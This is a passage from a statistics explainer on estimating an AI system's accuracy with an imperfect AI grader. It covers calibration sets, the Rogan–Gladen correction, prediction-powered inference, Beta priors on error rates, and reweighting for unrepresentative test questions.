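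AI grading is inexpensive, so n can be large enough to bring the first term close to zero, but the other two terms remain. For the system with p = 0.95, a calibration set of ten right and ten wrong answers leaves a standard error of 13 points, however many answers the AI grades. A set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers reduces it to 4 points.

For an accurate system, the error comes mainly from uncertainty about t, so most of the calibration answers should be right. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot set and using the results to decide how to split the remaining calibration answers between right and wrong. For this grader and system, about 164 of 200 calibration answers would be right under their rule, and the standard error would fall from 4.1 to 3.2 points.

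An evaluator with a calibration set could also ignore the AI grader and estimate accuracy from the human grades alone, which would be better in this example. If m randomly chosen answers have human grades, the raw proportion has a variance of 0.0475/m. The corrected AI estimate has a variance of about 0.19/m, four times as large, even with unlimited AI grading. Lee and colleagues compared seven AI judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. For every judge, the human votes alone gave the lower variance. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, correcting a small model's grades did better than using human grades alone. The correction is most useful when the grader is accurate and the system is right about half the time.

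A method called prediction-powered inference combines both sources. The estimate in its refined version is

human-graded accuracy + λ × (AI pass rate on all answers − AI pass rate on the calibration set)

where λ is chosen to reduce the variance, and λ = 0 means using the human grades alone. In this example the best λ is about 0.28. It cuts the variance by 20% compared with human grading alone, which is worth having but far less than a large pile of AI grades might suggest.

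This method needs the calibration answers to resemble the new ones. Suppose the calibration set comes from an older system with an accuracy of 0.75, and the new system's accuracy is 0.95. With λ = 1, the estimate for the new system averages 0.89. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction does not have this bias, because it uses only t and f, which can stay the same when accuracy changes.

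However, t and f may change too. A stronger system might make more convincing mistakes, which would raise f. Lee and colleagues mention that a response's length and style can affect AI judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this problem with an AI classifier that decided whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The calibration set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume the same error rates applied to them, an assumption it calls "plausible but untested".

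### Beta priors on the grader's error rates

A Bayesian version of the correction puts Beta priors on t and f as well as on p. If the grader passes 18 of 20 right answers and 4 of 20 wrong ones, uniform priors give a Beta(19, 3) posterior for t and a Beta(5, 17) posterior for f. The number of passes among n new answers follows a binomial distribution with probability f + (t − f)p. As in the clustered model, the evaluator can draw many combinations of p, t and f, weight each by the probability of the observed number of passes under those values, and estimate the posterior for p from the weighted draws.

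This keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. If t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 are known and p has a uniform prior, the posterior mean after ten passes out of ten is 0.89, whereas the formula gives 1.14. If the grader is hardly better than chance, the posterior for p stays close to its prior, while the formula can give almost any number.

Uncertainty about the grader also carries over to the posterior for p, which keeps some width even after a million AI grades because many combinations of p, t and f give the same expected pass rate. Lee and colleagues partly account for this uncertainty without a full Bayesian model. When they calculate their interval, they add one success and one failure to the record for each of the grader's rates, as a uniform prior would.

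The AI-reviewer paper accounts for dependence and grading errors in the same procedure. It resamples whole papers to keep related pairs together, and for each resample it draws new values for the classifier's two rates from binomial distributions. Drawing them from Beta posteriors would be safer with small calibration sets, because when an observed rate is 1, every binomial draw also gives exactly 1.

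Before calibrating a grader, an evaluator may also know roughly how high its error rates can be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate for this case. An informative Beta prior uses the same knowledge less strictly. It makes extreme error rates improbable without excluding them, so the evaluator can still learn from the results that their assumption about the grader was wrong.

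### Unrepresentative questions

The corrections so far assume that the test questions are a fair sample of the ones that matter. Suppose a system answers 95% of routine questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and its users ask equal numbers of each. Its accuracy in use is 77.5%, but its expected score on a test with 90% routine questions is 91.5%.

With a uniform prior, 18 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.97, which contains the accuracy in use. With 183 correct out of 200, the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.95 and no longer contains it, because the extra grades have narrowed the posterior around the wrong value.

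If the evaluator knows the mix of questions in use, they can correct the problem by estimating accuracy separately for each type and weighting the results by that mix. Suppose the 200 answers include 171 correct out of 180 routine questions and 12 correct out of 20 hard ones. The posterior means are 0.945 and 0.591, and their equally weighted average is 0.77. The standard deviation of this average is 0.05, compared with 0.02 from the simple update. Nearly all of it comes from having only 20 hard questions, so grading more routine questions would hardly reduce it.

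The weight given to each domain can affect an accuracy estimate more than the choice of prior. In another HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had an estimated accuracy of 0.47 on 1,257 coding questions and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives 0.78, while weighting the two domains equally gives about 0.66. Luettgau and colleagues call the pooled figure an overestimate, but whether it is one depends on how the estimate will be used. For a company that used the model almost entirely for reasoning questions, 0.66 would be too low.

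Weighting cannot help with a type of question that the test leaves out. If none of the 200 questions had been hard, the posterior for hard questions would equal the prior, and under a uniform prior its 95% interval would run from 0.025 to 0.975. The accuracy estimate for half of the system's use would then come only from the prior, and only grading some hard questions could improve that estimate.
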